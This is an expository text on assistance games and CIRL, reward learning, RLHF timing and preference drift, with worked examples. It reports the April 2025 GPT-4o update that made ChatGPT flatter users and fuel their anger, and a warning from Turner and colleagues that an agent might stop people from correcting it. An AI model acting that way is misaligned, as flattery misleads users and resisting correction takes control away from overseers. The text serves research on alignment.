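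Suppose the human acts as an expert, which in this literature means that she does the task as well as she can and ignores how her actions affect the AI's belief. She makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. When the AI sees two staples, it concludes that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 more staples. When it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

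This goes badly for someone who is almost indifferent. At $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and the 90 the AI then makes are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00 and the AI's output is worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 from the AI.

If the AI keeps responding in the same way, her first move determines the total for the whole game:

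| Human makes | AI makes | Value of everything to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | $51$ |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

She should switch from staples to one of each at the point where the two totals are equal:

$$92(1-\theta) = 51 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446.$$

Setting $92\theta = 51$ gives the upper end, $\theta = 51/92 \approx 0.554$. Between these values, she makes one of each.

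The AI has no reason to change its responses when she does this. Two staples now imply a mean $\theta$ of about 0.22, so the best response is still to make 90 staples. One of each implies a mean of 0.5, so the best response is still to make 50 of each. Neither player can do better by changing only their own policy, so this is an equilibrium.

The example proves the paper's Theorem 3, which states that there are apprenticeship games where the human's best response to the AI is not expert demonstration, even though the AI expects it. Write $\pi^E$ for the expert policy and $\mathrm{br}$ for the best response to a policy. In such games,

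$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E.$$

If an AI treats the human's behaviour as expert and responds to it optimally, the human has a reason to stop behaving like an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that help the system learn quickly.

Teaching adds little in this game, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it adds much. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the expert policy and the AI's response to it earn 69.00, while the teaching equilibrium earns about 69.27. If the AI knew $\theta$ from the start, the total would be about 69.28. Teaching therefore provides nearly all the benefit of knowing $\theta$ from the start, but that benefit is less than half a percent of the total.

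### Reading an action as a lesson

In the office game, the AI could keep treating the human as an expert without doing any harm. In a block-building example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the same assumption leads to the wrong result. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot will each add one more. The human wants one of two shapes. The first needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

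Suppose she wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. She places her block at the side. A perfect expert who wanted the first shape would always do this, and one who wanted the second would do it half the time, so the posterior probability of the first shape is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The robot still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. The human would have done no better by placing her block on top, since only someone who wanted the second shape would do that. Whenever the robot's prior for the first shape is below 1/3, she cannot get that shape. The paper calls this limit an inference ceiling. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the calculation already treats her as perfectly rational.

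The robot can avoid the problem by assuming that she thought about how it would interpret her move. If she wanted the second shape, she would then place her block on top, because a robot that treats her as an expert is more likely to respond correctly to that. A block at the side must therefore mean the first shape. As the robot assumes she is more rational, its posterior for that shape approaches 1, whatever its prior was. Researchers call the human's behaviour pedagogic and the robot's interpretation pragmatic.

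Neither person loses anything here, since starting on top works equally well for building the second shape. The paper proves that when every goal has its own identifying action and using it doesn't reduce the reward, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies. Computing this pair takes time proportional to $|\Theta| \times |\mathcal{A}^H| \times |\mathcal{A}^R|$, so these games avoid the difficulties of the general case.

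In other games, teaching does have a drawback. Malik and colleagues give an example in which the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). If she acts as an expert, she starts a sandwich with meat or bread at random, and soup with any of the three ingredients at random. If the robot initially considers the two recipes equally likely and then sees her choose bread, it can be only 60% sure that she wants a sandwich.

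In the optimal CIRL solution, the human picks up tomatoes first if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but it lets the robot infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have picked up tomatoes if she had wanted soup. In computed solutions with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the optimal human-robot pair always made the right meal, while pairs in which the human acted as if alone failed up to half the time.

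A person can signal her preferences through her actions only if she and the robot use the same code. Hadfield-Menell constructs a game in which a person demonstrates routes in a landscape without lava, and then the robot must decide whether to enter a landscape with lava. The possible demonstrators differ only in how they feel about lava, which some like as much as others dislike. Several routes are equally good, so a person could use her choice among them to tell the robot whether she likes lava. If the robot reads the code backwards, it enters the lava exactly when she wants it to stay out.

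In another equilibrium of the same game, the person chooses at random among the best routes and the robot guesses about lava. Neither can improve on this alone, though both would do better if they shared a code. Finding the best pair of policies therefore doesn't ensure that a real person and robot will use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in the original paper that nobody can program a person to follow her half of the solution.

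### The grid-navigation experiment

The 2016 paper also tests whether teaching helps in a larger apprenticeship game. In the first half of the game, a simulated human steers a robot around a two-dimensional grid. The robot then starts from a random position and navigates by itself. The reward at each location depends on how close it is to certain known points, called features. The parameter $\theta$ gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1, so being near a feature can raise or lower the reward.

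The robot used a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that assumes roughly expert behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstration. The expert demonstrator collected as much reward as possible along the way. The instructive demonstrator chose the path $\tau$ that maximised

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features along the path, so the first term is the reward she collects. The robot would expect a feature total of $\phi_\theta$ from someone with her true preferences. The second term penalises paths that would suggest different preferences to the robot, and $\eta$ sets the size of that penalty.

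In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that spot is. The instructive demonstrator visits both high-reward areas, so the robot infers a reward map much closer to the true one.

The researchers sampled 500 sets of reward parameters and tested each with both demonstrators. They ran the experiment with three features and with ten. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its inferred preferences and not on the true ones. Hadfield-Menell reports the averages in his thesis, where lower numbers are better:

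| Measure | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Distance between inferred and true rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With three features, instructive demonstrations removed almost all the regret. With ten, they cut it by about 73%, although the inferred rewards were only slightly closer to the true ones. The robot evidently learned enough to choose good routes on this grid while remaining wrong about much of what the human valued, and those errors could matter in another environment.

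A follow-up varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest when it expected her to be fairly good but imperfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many preferences would lead to the same path, so she has no way to show which of them is hers.

Both demonstrators were algorithms. The instructive one knew $\theta$ exactly and used a formula designed around the robot's method of inference, an advantage no ordinary user would have. The regret figures cover only the robot's later performance, so they leave out any reward the human sacrificed while teaching. The results are good evidence that instructive demonstrations help this kind of learner, but they don't show whether people would give such demonstrations. In a later pilot study with real people, which they describe as very preliminary,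 Malik and colleagues found some signs that people do teach when they work with a robot.

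## When human input arrives and what it can still change

A person's lesson can improve only the decisions that the AI has not yet made. The value of a late lesson depends on what the AI would have done without it.

### Reward learning as a game with an early deadline

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Shah, Freire and colleagues, compares the two designs within one framework. Rohin Shah, its first author, explained the argument on the TalkRL podcast. In a reward-learning system, one module estimates what the human wants and a second module acts on that estimate. In an assistance game, a single policy does both, and it gathers information about $\theta$ when that will increase its later reward.

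Reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two restrictions. The game is "communicative", meaning the human's actions only convey information and don't change the world. It also has two phases, and the human can communicate only in the first. By the end of that phase, the AI has an estimate of the reward, which may be a full probability distribution. In the second phase, the AI acts alone and maximises expected reward under that estimate. The apprenticeship version of CIRL has the same two phases, except that the human's demonstrations can also do useful work.

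Lifting the restrictions can't lower the best achievable reward, because the AI could still ask all its questions at the start and then work alone. But this holds only for optimal policies, and it assumes that the AI has an accurate model of the human and that planning takes no time or computation. Neither assumption is true of a real system.

One-shot RLHF is more restricted than the reward learning in this comparison because it normally passes on a single reward function fitted to other people's judgements.

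Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies need the same crust, so the robot can make the crust, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie. A reward learner can't form this plan, because it has to ask all its questions before it starts baking. It must either wait for Alice before starting or guess the filling, and if the three are equally likely, it will guess wrong two times in three. The single policy can start on the crust because its plan already has a branch for each answer she might give.

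The assistance agent's second advantage is that it can limit itself to questions that could affect its actions. Both designs can use active learning, where the system picks its own questions, but only the assistance agent can select them this way. Suppose the assistant writing the charity report is 80% sure that the director wants a short report. It has no idea whether she prefers bar charts or pie charts, but the charity has no data to chart. A system that asked whatever reduced its uncertainty most would ask about charts, since that answer resolves a full bit of uncertainty and the answer about length only 0.72 bits. But the answer about charts wouldn't change the report, while the answer about length would raise the expected value of the next chapter from 8 to the full 10.

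A reward learner could also choose questions by how useful the answers would be for later tasks, if its designer knew those tasks in advance. That may be realistic for a household robot with five chores, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot collects comparisons long before anyone knows that this director has no data for a chart.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theory gives a formula for the value of learning $\theta$ before acting:

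$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\max_a R(a,\theta)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[R(a,\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward of an agent that learns $\theta$ and then picks the best action. The second is the best average reward for an agent that must choose before learning $\theta$. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when the same action is best for every $\theta$, as with the question about charts.

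The office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the AI makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, is simple enough to work this out exactly. Counting only what the AI makes, and with every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, the averages are:

| What the AI knows before it acts | Average value of its output |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the prior | 50 |
| Which item the human made, if she acts as an expert | 67.5 |
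| The exact value of $\theta$ | 67.8 |

With no signal, the AI makes 50 of each. After seeing her make two staples, it makes 90 more staples, which are worth $90 \times 0.75 = 67.5$ on average. Knowing $\theta$ exactly would also let it make 50 of each whenever she is close to indifferent, which raises the average value to 67.8.

Full knowledge is therefore worth about 17.8, and one ordinary demonstration provides 17.5 of it, so anything she adds afterwards is worth at most 0.3. This is a good argument for collecting input once. Continued contact with the human adds very little if the designer knows the task in advance and the early input separates the cases that call for different actions.

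By Theorem 2 of the CIRL paper, uncertainty about the reward makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected reward and will learn nothing more. In the office-supplies game, for example, an AI that considers every $\theta$ equally likely and one that is certain $\theta$ is 0.5 both make 50 of each item if they will not hear from the human again. But if the human might still speak, the first AI should give up as much as 17.8 in reward to hear from her, while the second should give up nothing.

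Even without further input, a developer can make uncertainty about $\theta$ matter by telling the agent to avoid actions that would be terrible under some plausible $\theta$, but the agent then no longer maximises expected reward. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) argues that an assistant that only makes suggestions can be bolder than one that acts by itself, because the person can reject a bad suggestion.

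The value of asking also depends on when the next input would arrive anyway. After the director's two deletions, asking about length would add only about 0.6 to the expected value of the next chapter and take time she values at 1. If six chapters remain and she plans to read them all together at the end, a wrong guess would spoil all six, so asking is worth about 3.5. If she reads each chapter as it comes and objects to a bad one, a wrong guess would spoil only the first, and asking is again not worth her time.

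### Working before the answer arrives

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, work out what an agent should do before it learns its reward function. In their version of an assistance game, the human communicates nothing until a random time, then reveals the whole reward function. The paper compares the agent to an Uber driver with no customer yet, who should go somewhere close to a range of likely customers.

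Suppose the human has the same probability $p$ of speaking at each step. Turner and colleagues prove that until she speaks, the agent should act as if its reward in state $s$ were

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[V^*_\theta(s)\big],$$

with the discount factor reduced from $\gamma$ to $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar R$ is the mean reward under the agent's belief, and $V^*_\theta(s)$ is the most that the agent could earn from $s$ onwards if it knew $\theta$. The first term favours acting on the current best guess. The second favours states from which the agent could do well whatever the human turns out to want. The result also makes planning much easier, because it replaces a POMDP with an ordinary Markov decision process.

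In the charity example, suppose that the short and long reports are equally likely and that each step is a day. The assistant can commit to the short report, which earns 1 a day if the director wants it and 0 if she doesn't. Or it can do groundwork that both reports need, such as checking the accounts, which earns 0.3 a day and leaves the choice open. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the right report is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ in total, so committing now has an expected value of 5. If she speaks while the assistant is doing groundwork, it finishes that day's work and then starts the right report, which is worth $0.3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.3$. The formula then gives the value of doing groundwork until she speaks:

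$$\frac{(1-p)\times 0.3 + p \times 9.3}{1 - 0.9(1-p)}.$$

If the director will never speak, the value of groundwork is only 3, and the assistant should gamble on the short report. If she has a 20% chance of speaking each day, the value rises to 7.5, and groundwork is better. The two options are equally good when the daily chance $p$ is about 0.044, which means an average wait of a little over three weeks. The assistant is equally unsure about the report in all these cases, and only the director's availability changes what it should do.

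Turner and colleagues assume that the agent's behaviour doesn't affect when the human speaks. They warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might stop them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective, or might move too far away for them to reach it easily. Keeping options open helps the human only if she can still choose which one the agent takes.

Later input can also be better evidence. Woodward and colleagues object to collecting feedback before training. They note that when people explain a goal to each other, they keep communicating throughout and respond to what the learner does. The director may not know that she dislikes long methods sections until she has read one.

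People may also learn what they want as they go. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that helps a human choose repeatedly among options when she doesn't yet know how rewarding each one is. Some of her early choices are experiments, so a system that assumes each choice is roughly optimal given her preferences can misread them. This is a problem for any method that relies on early input. An assistance agent that assumes she already knows what she wants will also misread her, though it will also see her later choices.

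### Three clocks

Human input can change an assistant's policy weights, the reward model used to train it, and its inferences about the current user. These change at very different speeds.

| What changes | Whose input changes it | When the user sees the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's reading of this user | The user, through the conversation | In the next reply |
| The policy's weights | Nobody directly, if a fixed reward model scores the replies | When the developer releases a new version |
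| The reward model | Raters or users who supply new judgements | After the developer has also retrained the policy |

Calling one-shot RLHF offline is accurate for the reward model but misleading for the finished assistant. A language model takes the whole conversation as input, so its replies can change while its weights stay the same. If the director writes that her trustees won't read more than five pages, the same network that produced a 20-page draft can produce a five-page one.

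A CIRL agent doesn't need to change its weights during the game either, only its belief. Shah makes this point on TalkRL by separating how developers train a system from what it does afterwards. He thinks it is entirely possible to use human feedback to train a system that then acts as if it were in an assistance game. This is the strongest reply to the claim that RLHF can't respond to the user.

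Standard training, however, gives the assistant little reason to ask a question that won't help until three messages later, although developers can also train on whole conversations. Training may also have taught the assistant habits that the director's messages don't fully override. If the raters liked confident prose, the assistant may keep writing confidently about figures that she has called uncertain. What the assistant infers is also lost when the conversation ends, unless the product saves it.

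Developers can add explicit goal inference on top of a language model. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025) introduces GOOD, a method that uses language models to extract possible goals from a dialogue, propose new ones, discard unlikely ones and rank the rest. In the original CIRL definition, by contrast, the designer fixes the set of possible preferences before the game begins. If the director mentions in week four that a newspaper will print part of the report, a system like GOOD can add that goal to its list, provided the underlying language model recognises it.

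### Iterated RLHF and the two meanings of "online"

Iterated RLHF shortens the time between rounds of human feedback and retraining. An early example is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human judgements. In each cycle, people could judge what the latest policy was writing.

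Consumer products also go through repeated training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Each involved new post-training, with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL using reward signals from several sources. The updates came roughly every ten weeks on average, so the director could finish her six-week project between two of them.

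In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell gives a theoretical argument for revising the objective. He argues that if a fixed objective omits some of the things a person values, and those things compete for resources with the things it includes, then under fairly general conditions a system that keeps optimising it will eventually cause arbitrarily large losses. For example, if a developer rewards clear prose but not accuracy, an assistant that optimises harder will check fewer facts, because checking takes time it could spend polishing sentences. One of his remedies is a "dynamic incentive protocol", in which the person keeps updating the objective while the system works. Iterated RLHF is a slow version of this, run by the developer on behalf of everyone who uses the system.

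Inferring preferences during the task doesn't solve this problem by itself. Hadfield-Menell also shows that a robot whose model of a person omits something she cares about can keep making mistakes indefinitely, even as she keeps giving it orders. A CIRL agent that considers only the length and style of the report will never learn that she cares about accuracy. Someone has to add accuracy to the set of possible preferences. Under iterated RLHF, the raters might do so simply by marking down inaccurate replies.

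"Online RLHF" can mean repeatedly collecting new human judgements, but it often means only that the policy generates new replies during training and a fixed judge scores them. In the second sense, one-shot RLHF is online once the RL stage begins, while DPO on a fixed set of comparisons is offline.

When a paper reports that online training beats offline training, the reader has to check who scored the new replies. If a frozen reward model did, the experiment shows that training the policy on its own recent output helps, but it doesn't test whether newer human input would help. Suppose the reward model adds a point for a confident tone. Using it to score a million more replies won't correct that error, but a few dozen comparisons by people who check the facts might reveal it.

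### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

More input from users can also make an assistant worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

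An example shows how adding one signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 3 points above the honest one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest reply scores higher by $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering reply scores higher by $0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$. If the reference policy writes both equally often and the KL coefficient is 0.02, as in InstructGPT, a gap of 0.2 becomes odds of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, in favor of the higher-scoring reply. The change in weights therefore takes the policy from almost always honest to almost always flattering. OpenAI didn't publish its weights, so these numbers are illustrative.

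The tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Both steps were much quicker than another round of training would have been, because a new prompt takes effect without any change to the weights and OpenAI still had the old model.

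OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one reply just after reading it. A user who hears that her business plan is brilliant may press the button, then six months later regret following the advice. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which takes longer to measure.

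The episode is evidence that more input from real users does not always improve an assistant. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once, suspected that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, and published no experiment that isolated the effect of that data.

This was also not a test of CIRL, because the buttons fed a training run that changed the model for everyone, whereas an assistance agent would use one person's reaction to update its belief about that person. The agent could still make a similar mistake if its human model included the assumption that people approve only of replies that are good for them. Each thumbs-up for flattery would then raise the probability it assigns to more flattery being best for the user.

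### The price of frequent input

Asking for input takes up the user's time, and someone has to decide how much that time is worth. If the developer valued the time a question takes at 0.5 when it was really worth 1, the assistant would interrupt the charity director for an answer worth only 0.6. The right figure also varies, since her time is worth more during a board meeting than on a quiet afternoon.

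Frequent signals also tend to be noisy. The assistant's 94% confidence after two deletions depends on the 80% and 20% figures in its human model. Suppose half the time she isn't paying attention and is equally likely to delete or keep the paragraph. The true figures are then 65% and 35%, and two deletions should make the assistant only about 78% sure. At 78%, asking about the length adds more than 2 to the next chapter and is worth the interruption, but the assistant doesn't ask because it treats her clicks as more reliable than they are.

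Learning from repeated interaction may be slow as well. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the total shortfall after $T$ rounds, measured against roughly 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn, grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks at least as fast as about $T^{-1/4}$. At that slowest rate, halving it would take 16 times as many rounds. This is a worst-case guarantee and many games will go better, but one user writing one report may not provide enough rounds for the guarantee to be useful. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons starts with far more evidence, although it comes from other people.

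Fast updates leave less time for review. A developer can test a retrained model before anyone uses it, but nobody reviews the conclusions an assistant draws about the director during a conversation. Mistakes in those conclusions usually affect only her, though, and she can correct them in her next message. A mistake in the weights reaches every user at once. OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the GPT-4o update.

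In response to the episode, OpenAI said it would test specifically for sycophancy before releasing updates, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and sometimes give volunteers early access so they could comment before the general release.

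## What happens when preferences change

Suppose the charity director asks for a short report in week one and for more technical detail in week four. She may have wanted the detail all along, in which case the assistant misread her early requests. Two engineers may have joined her board and changed what she wants. Or the assistant's own drafts, with their long appendices, may have led her to want more detail. Her messages could be identical in all three cases. If the assistant misread her, it should reinterpret the old evidence. If her preference changed because of the new board members, the assistant should give the old evidence less weight. If the assistant's drafts changed her preference, someone has to decide whether the assistant should follow the new preference at all.

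Preference drift is any change in what a person or population wants. Influence is drift caused by the AI system's own actions. Standard CIRL models neither, because it assumes that the human's reward parameter $\theta$ is fixed, so the agent has to treat what it observes in week four as a correction to its week-one estimate of $\theta$. One-shot RLHF makes the same assumption when it fits a single reward to all the comparisons, regardless of when people made them.

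### A belief that allows for change

Suppose a person prefers either A or B, and each of her choices matches her true preference 80% of the time. The assistant starts at 50-50. Each choice of A multiplies the odds of A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so after ten in a row the odds are about a million to one. Then her preference switches to B. Each choice of B divides the odds by 4, so the assistant needs ten contrary choices to get back to even and an eleventh to favour B. Because one in five of her choices still points to A, this takes about 18 choices on average. If she had chosen A 100 times before switching, the assistant would need 101 contrary choices. The longer it has worked with someone, the more slowly it adapts to a change.

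The remedy is to allow for a switch between observations. Before each new choice arrives, the assistant computes

$$b^-_{t+1}(\theta') = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta'\mid\theta)\, b_t(\theta),$$

where $P(\theta'\mid\theta)$ is the probability that someone who wanted $\theta$ at one step wants $\theta'$ at the next. It then applies Bayes' rule as before. With a 5% chance of switching in either direction, a belief of $p$ in A becomes $0.95p + 0.05(1-p)$ before the next choice. Here is how the two beliefs respond to the same history:

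| Observations so far | Belief in A, no switching | Belief in A, 5% switching |
|---|---|---|
| Ten choices of A | 99.9999% | 98.3% |
| Then one choice of B | 99.9996% | 78% |
| Two choices of B | 99.998% | 43% |
| Three choices of B | 99.99% | 16% |
| Eleven choices of B | 20% | 2% |

The assistant that allows for switching favours B after two contrary choices, but its confidence that the person prefers A never rises above about 98.3%, however often she picks A. If her preference hasn't changed, any two consecutive choices still have a 4% chance of both being slips, and two slips are enough to make the assistant favour the wrong option.

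Allowing for drift also gives the assistant a reason to ask the same question twice. In the earlier example, a chapter of the right length is worth 10, one of the wrong length is worth 0, and asking subtracts 1. When the assistant is 98.3% sure of the right length, it should just write. After two steps with no new evidence, its belief falls to 89%, so writing at once is worth 8.9 and asking first is worth 9. If the assistant assumed that preferences were fixed, its belief would stay at 98.3% however long the director was away.

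Modeling changing preferences needs no new theory, because the hidden state of a POMDP can change. It does need one more assumption about the person, the rate at which her preferences switch. An assistant that assumes a 5% switching rate for someone who changes her mind once a year will keep mistaking her slips for changes in preference.

### Old comparisons in a reward model

A reward model can be just as slow to notice a change. Suppose 70% of the comparisons date from a period when A won 90% of the time, and 30% from a later period when A won 20%. A's pooled share is

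$$0.7\times 0.9 + 0.3\times 0.2 = 0.69.$$

The fitted gap is $\ln(0.69/0.31) \approx 0.80$ in favour of A, although people now choose B four times in five. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that writes A and B equally often, the trained policy writes A about 3,000 times as often as B. If the developer simply adds recent comparisons to the old ones, the model will favour B only once the recent ones make up more than 57% of the data.

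In non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), Son and colleagues give older comparisons less weight by adding one factor to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}}(\pi) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_{w,i})}{\rho(y_{l,i})}\Big).$$

Here $t_i$ is the time step at which someone made comparison $i$, and $T$ is the present. The factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to older comparisons, unlike the $\gamma$ in a Markov decision process, which discounts future rewards. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison 45 steps older than the newest one counts for about a tenth as much.

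To see the effect on the example, give every old comparison a weight of 0.1 and every recent one a weight of 1. A's share becomes

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.7\times 0.9 + 0.3\times 0.2}{0.1\times 0.7 + 0.3} = \frac{0.123}{0.37} \approx 0.33,$$

and the model now prefers B. Any weight below about 0.32 would have reversed the result. The old data still pull the estimate up from the true 20%, and the weighting uses up data. A hundred comparisons weighted this way carry roughly as much information as 45 that count equally, so if nothing had changed, the developer would have thrown away more than half of the evidence.

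In their analysis of NS-DPO, Son and colleagues assume that the total change in preferences has an upper limit and that the developer knows it. They prove that the policy's expected shortfall shrinks with the number of comparisons $n$ at a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$, whereas standard methods achieve $n^{-1/2}$ when preferences are fixed. At these rates, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many comparisons under drift and four times as many without it.

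Their experiments on language models used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and three datasets in which they created the drift themselves. In one, survey answers on global issues moved gradually from typical American opinions to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. In the others, reward models supplied the labels, and partway through the 100 time steps the researchers switched from one reward model to another or blended the two. They measured how often each trained policy picked the option preferred at the final step.

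On the survey data, NS-DPO scored above 60% and the standard methods about 55%. When nearly all the labels flipped shortly before the end, the gap reached about 20 percentage points. Adding the time step to the prompt, which in principle lets ordinary DPO learn the trend, made no meaningful difference. NS-DPO matched DPO when preferences didn't drift, so the lost data did little harm in that test.

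These results show that the weighting works when the kind of drift is known. In the experiments that switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score, the researchers set $\gamma$ using a formula that included the date of the switch. A developer with real data wouldn't know that date and might not know whether a switch had happened.

Other recent tests of drift, which also use simulated people, suggest that reweighting isn't enough, because a system that shows people only what they used to like gets little evidence that they have begun to like something else. In *PREFER* (2026), a system that writes personalised summaries of reviews learns which aspects of a product a user cares about. When the simulated user's interest moved from one aspect to another, the system adapted after a lag, because feedback arrives only after each summary. A version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered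 better than one that didn't.

*PEARL* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Three-quarters of its simulated users changed their preferences over the first three of ten training epochs, and every method's reward fell sharply. By the end, the method that had explored more during the change led a greedy one by 3.6 points. With this kind of exploration, the charity director would occasionally get a draft in a style she had already rejected.

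### Drift in real preference data

*PEARL* doesn't test preferences that keep changing at a constant rate, on the grounds that real ones settle after a transition. There is less evidence from real users than from simulations, but a large dataset of votes from the website Chatbot Arena shows a change that continued for more than a year. Visitors to the site read two models' answers side by side and vote for the better one, or mark both as bad. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), they judged unchanged models more harshly month after month.

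The study compares votes on the same pair of models at different dates. Among voters who stayed on the site for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.9 points a month. Later newcomers were also pickier on arrival than earlier ones. Measured changes in the prompts, the interface and the way the site served the models don't explain the trend. The drift on one model's pairs also predicts the drift on other models' pairs, which suggests that the voters changed rather than any particular model.

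In 2024, however, when voters did choose between two answers, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the year as at the start, even though their standards had risen. Since comparisons depend only on the difference between two rewards, a reward model fitted to them would have needed little correction for this kind of drift. A reward model fitted to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would have given steadily lower scores to models that hadn't changed.

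Rankings can also change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained models on participants' answers from one session and tracked the error on later questions. The error should grow with the number of questions since training if a participant's preferences have changed, but stay level if she is merely inconsistent. For some participants it did grow in three of four settings, and in the fourth the trend narrowly missed statistical significance. Growing error is better evidence of drift than a changed answer, which could be a slip.

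A changed rating may also reflect new information. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot's answer immediately and again when a related email arrived, 44 hours later on average. Eight people used it for two weeks and supplied 71 pairs of ratings. Their trust rating changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. Of the five qualities rated, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence when a study tests five qualities.

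One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy, relying on an answer from ChatGPT, then learned that the policy no longer existed. She wanted accurate answers both before and after she found out. An assistant that treated her lower rating of the answer as preference drift would look for a new preference when it should revise its estimate of the answer's quality. The same applies to people who are still discovering what they want.

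Sometimes the AI's behaviour seems to cause the change. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month while they used chatbots that sought a personal relationship to varying degrees. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging and likeable on average, but the appeal faded with exposure. The study concludes that short-term preferences, like those developers train on, overstate how much people approve of this behaviour in the long term.

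In two laboratory experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the shift lasts, which is why the researchers added a month-long study with OpenAI. A system that maximises how often people come back would benefit from such a shift, whether or not the conversations help them.

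### An assistance game with moving preferences

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* replaces the fixed $\theta$ with a sequence of preferences $\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(T)}$, which "nature" chooses before play begins. In each round, only the human sees the current preference. Preferences can change arbitrarily between rounds, so the model covers drift, but it excludes influence because the players' actions cannot alter the sequence.

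The paper measures success by assistance regret:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}\big) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}\big).$$

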